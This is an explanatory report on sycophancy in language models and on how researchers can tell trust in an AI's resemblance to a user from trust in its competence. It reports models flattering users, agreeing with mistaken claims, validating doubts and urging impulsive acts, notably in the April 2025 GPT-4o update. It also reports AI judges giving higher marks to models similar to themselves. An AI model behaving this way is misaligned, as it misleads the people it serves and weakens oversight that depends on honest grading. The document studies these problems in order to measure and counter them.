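Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between two answers to the same question. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 such choices. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices.

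Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. People also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the data don't suggest that agreement outweighs everything else.

The same researchers ran a real version of the selection example. They generated up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest on a preference model, a model trained to predict which answers people will prefer, that had been used in training Anthropic's Claude 2. Choosing from more answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy. The chosen answers less often gave in to a user's wrong suggestion or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Yet when Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts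 a model towards higher-scoring answers, the model repeated mistakes about poems more often and gave more biased feedback on users' work.

In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues told a model to write convincing answers that agreed with common misconceptions, and generated 4,096 answers for each misconception. For the most difficult misconceptions, the answer that the preference model scored highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%, so the preference model often scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

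These models are very old now. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) revisited the question with a better measure. It counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't a fault.

In three datasets in which people chose between two answers, they preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest when the user was right.

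The results seem to depend on who does the rating. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries, people favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. This shows that ratings don't always favour flattery, but the two groups saw different answers and had different instructions, so the contrast isn't purely a difference between people.

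Developers also use AI models as judges during training, and the wording of the judge's instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

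The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on criteria for 20 values and, separately, on criteria that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap appeared for all 20 values and grew throughout training. This is direct evidence of the drift the argument predicts, but the drift was small, and the researchers had picked values likely to cause it. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

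### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw it because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

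The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard tests also looked good, although none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response.

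The trial with users unsurprisingly missed the problem, since OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then checked it partly by measuring that approval. Asking the same kind of judge the same kind of question can't expose a model that has learned to please its judges. The testers were more useful because they judged the model's behaviour rather than whether they enjoyed its answers.

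This single case can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because several things changed at once. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had observed that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. That is a fair argument for letting people adjust a chatbot, but a chatbot that adapts to each user also has more opportunities for mimicry.

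### How sycophancy affects trust and judgement

Sycophancy is a more serious problem if people trust sycophantic systems more. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from an internet forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI's reply that sided with either the writer or the readers. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o.

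In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated their own behaviour as more right than people who used the other version did, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI's competence and its morals more, each by a little under half a point, and were more willing to use it again. Some people in both groups described the AI as "objective" and "fair".

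However, the researchers had told the other version to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Because that version was hostile to the user's side rather than neutral, people may have marked it down for disapproving of them rather than rewarded the first version for approving. Rosenbaum raised the same problem with Byrne's bogus strangers. The live experiment also had no independent verdict on who was right, so only the forum disputes show that the AI moved people away from an outside judgement.

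Naveed and Fain compared an ordinary model with one objective and two sycophantic personas. They asked 200 people to discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. People gave the objective persona an average trust rating of 3.73 out of 5 and the ordinary model 4.26. The sycophantic personas scored no higher than the ordinary model on trust, respect or satisfaction.

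On this evidence, users don't keep rewarding extra sycophancy. The ordinary model already agreed with users' stated views in 72% to 80% of test questions, and people may not have noticed or valued more agreement. But users also didn't rate the strongly sycophantic persona significantly lower than the ordinary model, even though it was far less accurate under pressure. A developer who relied on these ratings would have rejected the most accurate persona and had little basis for choosing among the other three.

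Two things limit this conclusion. The objective persona may have lost trust because of its tone rather than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy in separate tests, so the raters never saw the sycophantic persona abandon a correct answer.

Agreeing with people can also affect how sure they are. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective persona and in 4% of those with the ordinary model, though people changed their opinions about equally often with each. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which political conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. A chatbot that never challenges people might therefore make their opinions harder to correct later, even if it doesn't change those opinions.

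### When people notice the flattery

Other experiments have found that sycophancy lowers trust. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half had help from ordinary ChatGPT and half from a version that always agreed with their first answer. They had to use the chatbot for the first question and could choose whether to use it for the other two. Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it for every question and followed its answers, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version.

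Following a chatbot that always agrees with you just means keeping your first answer, so these 29 people may not have trusted it. Of the 16 who followed it throughout without learning the correct answers, 15 said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate. Average trust ratings fell significantly only among people who learned the correct answers.

Carro's chatbot was easy to see through because it exaggerated its agreement and people asked it about facts they knew they might have wrong. Someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly has no such check, and may want support as well as a verdict.

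In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) separated the effects of agreement and praise. They asked 224 people to discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards their opinion or kept presenting both sides, and was either full of compliments or neutral in tone. People then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

| Tone | Moved towards the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
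|---|---:|---:|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with the user made the chatbot seem less authentic when it was complimentary but more authentic when it was neutral, and seeming more authentic was linked to higher trust. The interaction was only just statistically significant, so the pattern needs confirmation. But it makes sense that people become suspicious when a chatbot praises them and changes its position to suit them in the same conversation.

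These studies therefore only partly answer the mimicry argument. They show that obvious flattery can fail, which gives developers who rely on ratings a reason to avoid it, but they don't show that quiet agreement lowers ratings. If Sun and Wang are right, selecting systems by trust ratings would remove the compliments and keep the agreement, making the sycophancy harder to recognise.

### How easily models agree, and how easily developers can stop them

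Models can easily be made more agreeable without training them or telling them to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph description of an invented user, followed by a message from that user. The description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. A description of somebody else made little difference.

The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a model can have a lot of information about its user without agreeing much more often when it shouldn't. The researchers designed the messages to push models toward agreeing, so the figures don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

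Developers can also work against sycophancy directly. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It qualifies this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging. A score that only counted disagreements would also reward mimicry, because a system could score well by objecting to sound plans to look independent.

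The remaining sycophancy seems to be concentrated where answers are hard to check. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People discussing these two topics may have stated strong views or pushed back more when Claude disagreed. A developer can't correct sycophantic answers on these topics as easily as a wrong date, because there is often no agreed answer to train on.

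### Scores based on unseen decisions

An alignment score can avoid much of this if the trustor decides a set of cases in private and the system decides the same cases without access to the trustor's answers. Copying the trustor's manner won't raise the score, because it counts only decisions, and the system can't echo opinions of the cases that it hasn't been given. To score well, it has to predict what the trustor would do, which requires some information about their priorities.

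Sycophancy in conversation is therefore poor evidence about scores based on resemblance. The first premise is true of these scores by definition, because they measure resemblance. For chat ratings, it is an empirical claim that the evidence only partly supports.

The second premise also holds for unseen decisions, because a system can raise its score by learning to make the trustor's mistakes. On questions with right answers, very high agreement is a sign of this, as it was with adviser A. If a doctor is right in 90 of 100 cases, any agreement beyond 90 must come from shared mistakes. A system that agrees with the doctor in 97 cases must share at least 7 of the doctor's 10 mistakes, so it can be right in at most 93.

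Up to 90%, a higher score may well reflect better decisions, and it usually will if the trustor is skilled. Resemblance and quality are then positively correlated, as in the top row of the table for the ten systems. Above 90%, a developer who keeps raising the score is making the system copy the trustor's mistakes. In triage, this threshold may be unknown because many cases have no agreed answer.

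This kind of resemblance may be harder to produce. Hu and colleagues could steer a model towards a general priority with little more than a prompt, but copying one person's particular mistakes takes more data. Even in the 30 to 50 answers that Cohn and colleagues wanted for a profile, a doctor who is wrong 10% of the time would make only three to five mistakes. That is probably too few for a system to learn a pattern from, unless the mistakes all have the same cause.

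Systems steered by a profile of priorities should copy fewer mistakes than systems trained directly on someone's past decisions, because they take their medical facts from the underlying model. But a profile can still record a mistake as a priority. If the doctor who underestimates abdominal wounds keeps passing over patients who have them, the profile may record that the doctor cares less about saving the most lives. A system steered by that profile would apply this supposed preference to patients with different injuries, where the doctor would have made no mistake.

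The protection also depends on what researchers do after the score is calculated. If researchers in the In the Moment programme keep whichever attributes raise trust ratings, they are again selecting for approval, even though the system never saw the answers it had to match.

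## Why a link between resemblance and trust can mislead

Keeping an attribute because it goes with higher trust ratings makes sense only if the attribute causes them, and a correlation between resemblance and trust doesn't establish that. People may trust the systems most like them because everyone trusts those systems, or because those systems are usually right. Common measures of resemblance make these explanations hard to tell apart, but better comparisons can separate them.

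### When most people share the popular trait

Suppose medics rate their trust in two AI systems, one cautious and one bold, and give these invented ratings.

| | Cautious AI | Bold AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious medics | 5 | 3 |
| Bold medics | 4 | 4 |

Medics would give these ratings if they all started from 3 and added one point for a cautious AI and one point for an AI that resembled them.

With equal numbers of cautious and bold medics, matched pairs average 4.5 and mismatched pairs 3.5, a gap of 1.0 that exactly equals the effect of resemblance. With nine cautious medics to every bold one, matched pairs average (9 × 5 + 4)/10 = 4.9 and mismatched pairs (9 × 3 + 4)/10 = 3.1. The gap grows to 1.8, although each type of medic gives the same ratings as before and resemblance still accounts for only 1.0.

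The other 0.8 comes from the cautious AI's general popularity, because that AI is in 90% of the matched pairs and only 10% of the mismatched ones. The gap would be 0.8 even if medics didn't care about resemblance. If nine in ten medics were bold instead, the same popularity would shrink the gap to 0.2 and nearly hide a real effect.

Inflated gaps are probably more common than shrunken ones, because people tend to describe themselves as having more good traits than bad ones. Wood and Furr (2016) showed that some apparent effects of similar personalities are really effects of favourable personalities. Borkenau and Leising (2016), in *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, explain the problem with an invented person, Tim, whose traits they score from 0 to 9. The table below adds an invented AI assistant.

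| | Lazy | Self-assured | Friendly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average person | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Tim | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| AI assistant | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Tim minus average | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| AI assistant minus average | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Tim's scores on the three traits have a correlation of 0.90 with the assistant's. They look this similar mainly because both are more friendly than lazy, like nearly everyone. Subtracting the average person's scores from both changes the correlation to −0.98, because Tim is lazier and less friendly than average and the assistant is the opposite. Correlations across only three traits are often extreme, but the same reversal can happen with more traits.

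Liking can also produce this false resemblance. Borkenau and Leising cite studies in which people described those they liked in more typical, and so more favourable, terms. A user who thinks well of themselves and of a chatbot will tend to describe both favourably, so the descriptions will match even if the user and the chatbot share nothing distinctive.

Subtracting the average doesn't remove every effect of favourable traits. An unusually kind person and an unusually kind chatbot still match after the subtraction, and the person may like the chatbot only for its kindness. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* instead predicts satisfaction from both the distance between two profiles and how positive they are. This shows whether similarity still matters among pairs whose profiles are equally positive.

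A similar correction works for decisions. If 80% of medics make the same choice in each triage case, an AI that always makes that choice will agree with the average medic 80% of the time, even with no information about that medic. Researchers can compare how often an AI agrees with the medic it is meant to match with how often it agrees with other medics. If the rates are 85% and 80%, only 5 percentage points reflect a personal match.

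### Splitting each rating into parts

To separate a system's general popularity from its appeal to people who resemble it, researchers can ask many trustors to rate the same systems. They can then use the social relations model, which Kenny (2021) developed with Larry La Voie in the late 1970s to study how people see one another. For AI systems, it can be written as

rating = overall average + trustor effect + system effect + pairing effect

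The trustor effect is how far above or below average a person rates systems in general. The system effect is how far above or below average people in general rate a particular system. The pairing effect is the part of that person's rating of that system that the overall average and the other two effects don't account for. Suppose the overall average is 4, a medic's average rating is 4.5 and a system's average rating is 5. The model predicts that this medic will give this system 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5. If the medic gives it a 6, the pairing effect is 0.5.

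*Social Relations Model* (Locke, 2016) gives three possible explanations for why one team member trusts another. The first may be a trusting person, the second may be someone everybody trusts, or the trust may be specific to the two of them. Only the last could be an effect of resemblance between them. A study in which each person rates a single system can't distinguish these explanations.

Even with many trustors and systems, one rating per pair isn't enough, because a single measurement of the pairing effect also includes chance influences, such as the rater's mood that day. Locke recommends measuring trust on several occasions or with several scales. This separates the pairing effect, which recurs across measurements, from error.

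When people rate each other, Kenny reports, pairing effects, which are specific to who is rating whom, account for 57% of the variation in liking and 42% of the variation in ratings of personality. But in three studies of first impressions, after at most about ten minutes together, the stability of these effects averaged 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Among people who met for an hour on four days in a row, it was 0.76 from one day to the next, compared with 0.98 for the effect of the person being rated. If people form impressions of chatbots in the same way, much of a system's special appeal to a particular user in a short trial may be gone by the next conversation.

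The effect of resemblance is also harder to measure when most trustors are alike. With nine cautious medics and one bold one, the AI systems' average ratings are 4.9 and 3.1. Subtracting each system's average from its ratings also removes most of the effect of resemblance, because the cautious AI's average already includes the extra points from the many medics who resemble it. The gap between matched and mismatched pairs is then only 0.36, although the true effect is 1.0. A regression that estimates the effects of the system and of matching together gives the correct 1.0, but this estimate depends heavily on the one bold medic, so a study of resemblance needs to recruit enough people with unusual priorities.

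The model has two further limits. First, a high system effect shows that people in general trust a system, but they may trust it because it is polished rather than because it decides well. Second, the method works only if everyone judges the same fixed version of the system. If a system adapts to each user, the model attributes the resulting popularity to the system and shows no pairing effect.

### What difference scores leave out

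The medics are either cautious or bold, but researchers usually measure traits on a scale. A common shortcut is to calculate a difference score, the gap between the AI's level of a trait and the trustor's, and test whether trust falls as the gap grows.

Trust can fall as the gap between a person and an AI system widens, even if the person's own level is irrelevant. Suppose a group of medics all score 8 out of 10 for caution and rate four AI systems that score 2, 4, 6 and 8. The medics prefer cautious systems, so they give them trust ratings of 3, 4, 5 and 6 respectively. The gaps between medic and system are 6, 4, 2 and 0, so trust correlates perfectly with the gap, falling by half a point for every point of difference. Yet a medic who scored 2 might have given the same ratings.

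*Ten Difference Score Myths*, by the management researcher Jeffrey Edwards, describes this mistake in published work. Many studies found that employees' satisfaction correlated with the difference between what they experienced in a job and what they had expected, and concluded that employees are satisfied when a job meets their expectations. Later studies that analyzed experience and expectation separately found that satisfaction depended on the experience, whatever people had expected.

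Asking people directly how well two things match doesn't solve the problem, though it is a popular approach. Edwards reanalysed a study that asked people how much of each of 13 job features they had, how much they wanted, and how far apart the two were. For the typical feature, the first two answers explained only 28% of the variation in the third. People who say an AI system is similar to them may likewise be reporting something other than a comparison of its traits with their own.

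The other is to keep the difference score and control for the two levels in the same regression, which changes what the difference score means. Let X be the AI's caution and Y the trustor's, and suppose the regression gives

trust = 5 − |X − Y| + X − Y

Trust falls by two points for every point by which the AI is less cautious than the trustor, but it stays at 5 when the AI is more cautious, because the terms cancel. The negative coefficient on the gap therefore doesn't mean that every mismatch lowers trust. These trustors want an AI that is at least as cautious as they are, but it doesn't have to be like them.

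### Testing whether a match is best

Edwards's own solution, which Edwards explains in *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology*, is to keep the two levels separate and add their squares and product:

trust = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y²

A squared difference score is a special case of this equation. Since (X − Y)² = X² − 2XY + Y², using the score assumes that b₁ and b₂ are zero, that b₃ equals b₅, and that b₄ is −2 times b₃. Researchers can test these assumptions with the full equation, and Edwards reports that they are usually wrong.

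In his example, 358 job seekers rated how much variety a job offered, how much they wanted, and how satisfied they would be. Expected satisfaction was higher when people wanted a lot of variety and the job offered it than when they wanted little and the job offered little. By the published equation, it also peaked when a job offered about 1.1 points more variety than the person wanted, not when the two matched exactly. People's wishes still mattered, because those who wanted more variety expected to be most satisfied with more varied jobs.

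The equation describes a surface whose horizontal axes are the AI's level and the trustor's level, and whose height is trust. A congruence effect means that trust is highest when the two levels are equal. *Foundations of Response Surface Analysis for Congruence Hypothesis* (2025), a tutorial from the Change Lab at Stanford University, sets out Humberg and colleagues' conditions for this effect.

| What must be true | In the equation |
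|---|---|
| The surface's ridge follows the line where X equals Y | Ridge has intercept 0 and slope 1 |
| At the midpoint of both scales, a small mismatch in one direction is no better than in the other | b₁ − b₂ = 0 |
| Trust falls as the two levels move apart | b₃ − b₄ + b₅ < 0 |
| Strict version only: trust is the same for every matched pair | b₁ + b₂ = 0 and b₃ + b₄ + b₅ = 0 |

Without the last row, this is the broad version. It allows cautious trustors to trust cautious AIs more than bold trustors trust bold AIs, as long as a match is the best option for both.

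Passing the broad tests doesn't always establish that similarity matters, as the tutorial's own example shows. One person reported how dominant they and their partner had been in 866 social interactions, and how happy they felt. The data satisfied all the broad conditions, and the tutorial concludes that the person was happier when the two were similarly dominant. But the estimated coefficient on the product of the two dominance ratings, b₄, was 0.000, and without a product term, the effect of the partner's dominance can't depend on the person's own. This person was happiest when both were moderately dominant and, according to the equation, would have preferred a moderately dominant partner even when the person was very dominant or very submissive.

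The example failed the strict version because happiness fell when both people became more extreme together. It passed the broad version partly because its estimates were imprecise. The slope of the ridge should be 1, but the data were compatible with anything from about −32 to 37, so failing to show that the slope differs from 1 is very weak evidence that it equals 1. Anyone who uses the broad version should therefore also check that b₄ is clearly positive, which would mean that the best level for the AI rises with the trustor's.

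A study can also fail these tests even though resemblance matters. Edwards's job seekers wanted more variety than an exact match would give them, but the ideal amount was still higher for those who wished for more. Similarly, trustors might all want an AI slightly more cautious than themselves, so a cautious trustor would want a more cautious AI than a bold trustor would. Knowing this is more useful to an AI designer than knowing whether an exact match is best.

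Researchers disagree about how much of the published work is still supported after reanalysis. Yao and Ma reanalysed 31 studies in 2023. Matta and Frank (2025) report that, if each study is judged by the kind of congruence it proposed, the reanalysis differs from the original conclusions in nine studies rather than 28. Much of the dispute is about what should count as congruence, but even nine is nearly a third of the studies.

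Alignment scores have the same weakness as difference scores because they reduce a person's tendencies and an AI's to one number. The correlation between alignment scores and trust in the triage studies therefore can't show whether medics wanted an AI like themselves or one with more of some attribute that most of them had.

### Agreement between people who are right

Accuracy can also create a link between resemblance and trust, because two decision-makers who are usually right will often agree. A doctor who is right 90% of the time would agree on 86% of cases with an independent system that is right 95% of the time, and on 58% of cases with one that is right 60% of the time. If the doctor learns from patients' outcomes that the first system is better and so trusts it more, the more trusted system will also be the one that agrees with the doctor more often, even if the doctor pays no attention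 to agreement.

The remedy is to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a measure called error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues had introduced to compare the mistakes of people and image classifiers:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

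The expected agreement is the chance that two independent parties are both right or both wrong, given each one's accuracy. The result is 0 if they agree as often as independent parties would, and 1 if they always agree. The trustor in the earlier invented example was right 70% of the time, which gives these results for the two advisers.

| | Accuracy | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Corrected agreement |
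|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adviser A | 70% | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Adviser B | 85% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |

Adviser B agrees with the trustor on nearly two thirds of the questions, no more often than expected from its accuracy. Adviser A agrees far more often than expected from its accuracy because it shares most of the trustor's mistakes.

Corrected agreement can't reach 1 when two parties differ in accuracy, so it needs careful interpretation. If B made all its mistakes on questions that the trustor also got wrong, the two would agree on 85% of the questions, but corrected agreement would be only 0.58, the highest possible value for an adviser of B's accuracy.

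Corrected agreement can also rise because a trustor and an adviser find the same questions hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each of them gets 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. Even if their mistakes are independent within each half, corrected agreement over the whole set is about 0.18, because both make most of their mistakes on the hard questions. Calculating it separately for easy and hard questions would give 0 for each.

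### AI judges that favour similar models

Error consistency had two drawbacks for Goel and colleagues, who wanted to compare language models with each other. It counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. It also does not account for the probabilities the models assign to each answer. If one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models choose different answers even though their probabilities are almost the same.

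Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), uses the same formula with different inputs. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For the pair above, this is 0.49 × 0.51 + 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.50. Expected agreement is calculated on the assumption that each model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. With four options, for example, the expected agreement between advisers who are right 70% and 85% of the time is 0.7 × 0.85 + (0.3 × 0.15)/3 = 61%.

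The researchers used CAPA to study AI judges, language models that developers use to grade other models' answers. They asked 39 models the same 8,707 difficult questions, from 14 fields, twice. The first time, the models chose from a list of options, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the models' accuracy and their similarity to the judges. The second time, the models answered in their own words, and nine judges marked these responses right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

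The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

Part of the correlation was due to accuracy, because weaker models tended to be less similar to the more capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. The three largest judges had correlations between 0.35 and 0.45, so more capable judges may be less affected, though still affected.

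Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, another name for like-me bias in recruiters. It can occur without favouritism. A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it has already learned, so it will pass a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. The trustor in the earlier example would do the same if they used their own answers to mark both advisers, and would wrongly put A ahead of B. An independent answer key would prevent this error, but blind grading would not, because the error doesn't depend on the judge recognising whose answer it is marking.

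The evidence is only correlational, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it less capable. The control for accuracy is also imperfect because it uses the models' results on multiple-choice questions, and a model that does poorly on those may do better when answering in its own words. If such models also tend to resemble the judges, some of the apparent bias may be accurate scoring.

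Using several AI judges would help if they made different mistakes. But Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so shared difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. These models are now old, and newer ones may differ. If the trend has continued, a panel of the best AI judges could agree on a wrong answer and give the highest mark to the model most similar to them.

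## Tests that tell trust in resemblance from trust in competence

Researchers can correct for accuracy and popularity only if they have collected the right comparisons. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its doctors trust a diagnostic system because it is accurate or because it tends to agree with them. It could find out with a series of tests, some of which don't require doctors.

### Varying agreement and accuracy separately

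The hospital needs at least four systems. At each of two levels of accuracy, one system should often agree with the doctor and one should agree less often. Not every combination is possible, because accuracy limits agreement. If a doctor is right on a share *t* of yes-or-no cases and a system on a share *p*, then

|*t* + *p* − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |*t* − *p*|

A doctor who is right 70% of the time will agree with a system that is right 85% of the time in 55% to 85% of cases. If the system is right 70% of the time, the range is 40% to 100%. Either system could therefore agree with the doctor in 60% or 80% of cases. Pairing each accuracy rate with each of these agreement rates gives four systems, whose results over 200 cases are shown below.

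| Accuracy | Agreement | Both right | Both wrong | Only doctor right | Only system right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 85% | 80% | 135 | 25 | 5 | 35 |
| 85% | 60% | 115 | 5 | 25 | 55 |
| 70% | 80% | 120 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 70% | 60% | 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

If doctors trust the first system more than the second, the reason can't be overall accuracy. The preference may still lead to more mistakes, because a doctor who always knew when to defer to the system would get 175 cases right with the first and 195 with the second.

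Researchers can build such systems by reversing some of the correct answers, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did. This gives them full control, but the mistakes are artificial. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues used real mistakes in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022). They trained two models to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Both were right about 66% of the time, but they disagreed about some defendants. The researchers switched between the models so that the advice matched people's first answers on nine, five or one of ten hard cases.

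This method kept the advice's accuracy roughly constant only because people were right on about 45% of the hard cases, which is close to chance. If they had been right on 70%, advice that matched nine in ten of their answers would have been right about 66% of the time, and advice that matched one in ten would have been right about 34% of the time.

Researchers should also ask doctors how accurate and how similar each system seemed. Kadambi and colleagues found that more competent chatbots also seemed more similar to their users, so perceived similarity can't replace the level of agreement that the researchers set. Most of the work comes at the start, because each doctor has to answer many cases with known answers before anyone can build the systems.

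### Systems tuned to other people

When a system is tuned to resemble a particular person, for example by sharing their priorities in triage, that person should also judge systems tuned to other people. For example, researchers could tune one system to Dr Ahmed and another to Dr Baker, then have both doctors rate both systems.

| | Ahmed's system | Baker's system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dr Ahmed's rating | 6 | 4 |
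| Dr Baker's rating | 5 | 5 |

The effect of personal resemblance is half of (6 + 5) − (4 + 5), or 1 point. Ahmed's system is more popular overall, but this doesn't affect the result because the system is counted once on each side of the subtraction. If only Dr Ahmed had taken part, the effect would have looked twice as large.

Park and colleagues applied a similar principle to chatbots' advice on everyday dilemmas. They wrote four replies to each dilemma and assigned them according to each participant's values, so a reply that matched one participant's reasons could match another's decision instead. They also had 42 people check the replies without seeing the intended labels. The checkers had to identify the recommendation and the value behind it at least 85% of the time, and their success could differ by no more than 5% between those who endorsed the value and those who didn't. Without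 this check, participants might prefer a matching reply just because it was clearer.

This design takes more of each trustor's time. Like the social relations model, it also needs fixed systems and enough trustors with unusual priorities.

### How much accuracy people give up

Ratings don't show how much accuracy a doctor would sacrifice for a similar system. A discrete choice experiment can. As *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains, this method assumes that people choose the option with the most value to them, and it infers the value of each feature from repeated choices. For two systems X and Y, a simple version is

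log odds of choosing X = *a* × (difference in accuracy) + *r* × (difference in resemblance)

Resemblance is 1 for a system tuned to the doctor who is choosing and 0 for one tuned to somebody else. Suppose that when two systems are equally accurate, doctors choose the one tuned to them 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5, so *r*, the weight on resemblance, is log 1.5, or about 0.41. Suppose also that when neither system is tuned to them and one is 10 points more accurate, they choose the more accurate one 69% of the time. The log odds are then 0.80, so *a*, the weight on accuracy, is 0.08 per point.

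Dividing *r* by *a* gives about 5, so these doctors would on average give up about 5 percentage points of accuracy for a system tuned to them. If they always followed that system, they would make about 50 more mistakes in every 1,000 decisions.

The model also predicts that doctors will choose a system tuned to them 40% of the time when it is 10 points less accurate than the alternative. Researchers should include such pairs, because a rate far from 40% would mean that doctors don't simply add resemblance and accuracy together. Researchers should also estimate the trade-off for each doctor, since an average of 5 points could come from some doctors who would give up no accuracy and others who would give up 10 points or more.

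Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, applied a model of this kind to real experience. 287 people played a game of catching moving targets with pairs of AI partners and then chose the one they preferred. They tended to choose partners whose playing style they had rated as similar to their own, while the scores of player and partner had no clear effect. These data can't be used to usefully estimate the trade-off between similarity and performance, because the calculation divides by the effect of performance, which was close to zero. The study also measured perceived rather than actual similarity.

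How researchers ask the question can change the answer. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey in which dermatology patients gave more weight to explainability (26.6%) than to accuracy (20.6%). But when members of UK citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate and a more explainable healthcare system, 86% to 92% chose accuracy. Another weakness of hypothetical choices is that patients are unlikely to face them in practice, as *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* acknowledges. Researchers can reduce this problem by having people use the adviser they choose on the next set of cases and paying them for right answers.

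The hospital should also ask people separately which system they would take advice from and which they would let act for them, with "neither" as a possible answer to each question. Park's participants rejected all the chatbots much more often when the chatbots would act for them.

### Behaviour in conflict cases

To see what doctors do with advice, researchers can ask them to answer each case, show them the system's answer, and let them change their own. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use two rates to describe the result:

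- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the trustor switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the trustor was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the trustor keeps their own answer, out of those where the trustor was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both rates count only conflict cases. In the invented data below, two systems earn the same trust rating.

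| | System C | System D |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average trust rating out of 7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Wrong trustor switched to right AI | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Right trustor resisted wrong AI | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| **Relative AI reliance** | **50%** | **70%** |
| **Relative self-reliance** | **40%** | **80%** |
| Switched, all conflict cases | 80 of 150 | 80 of 150 |
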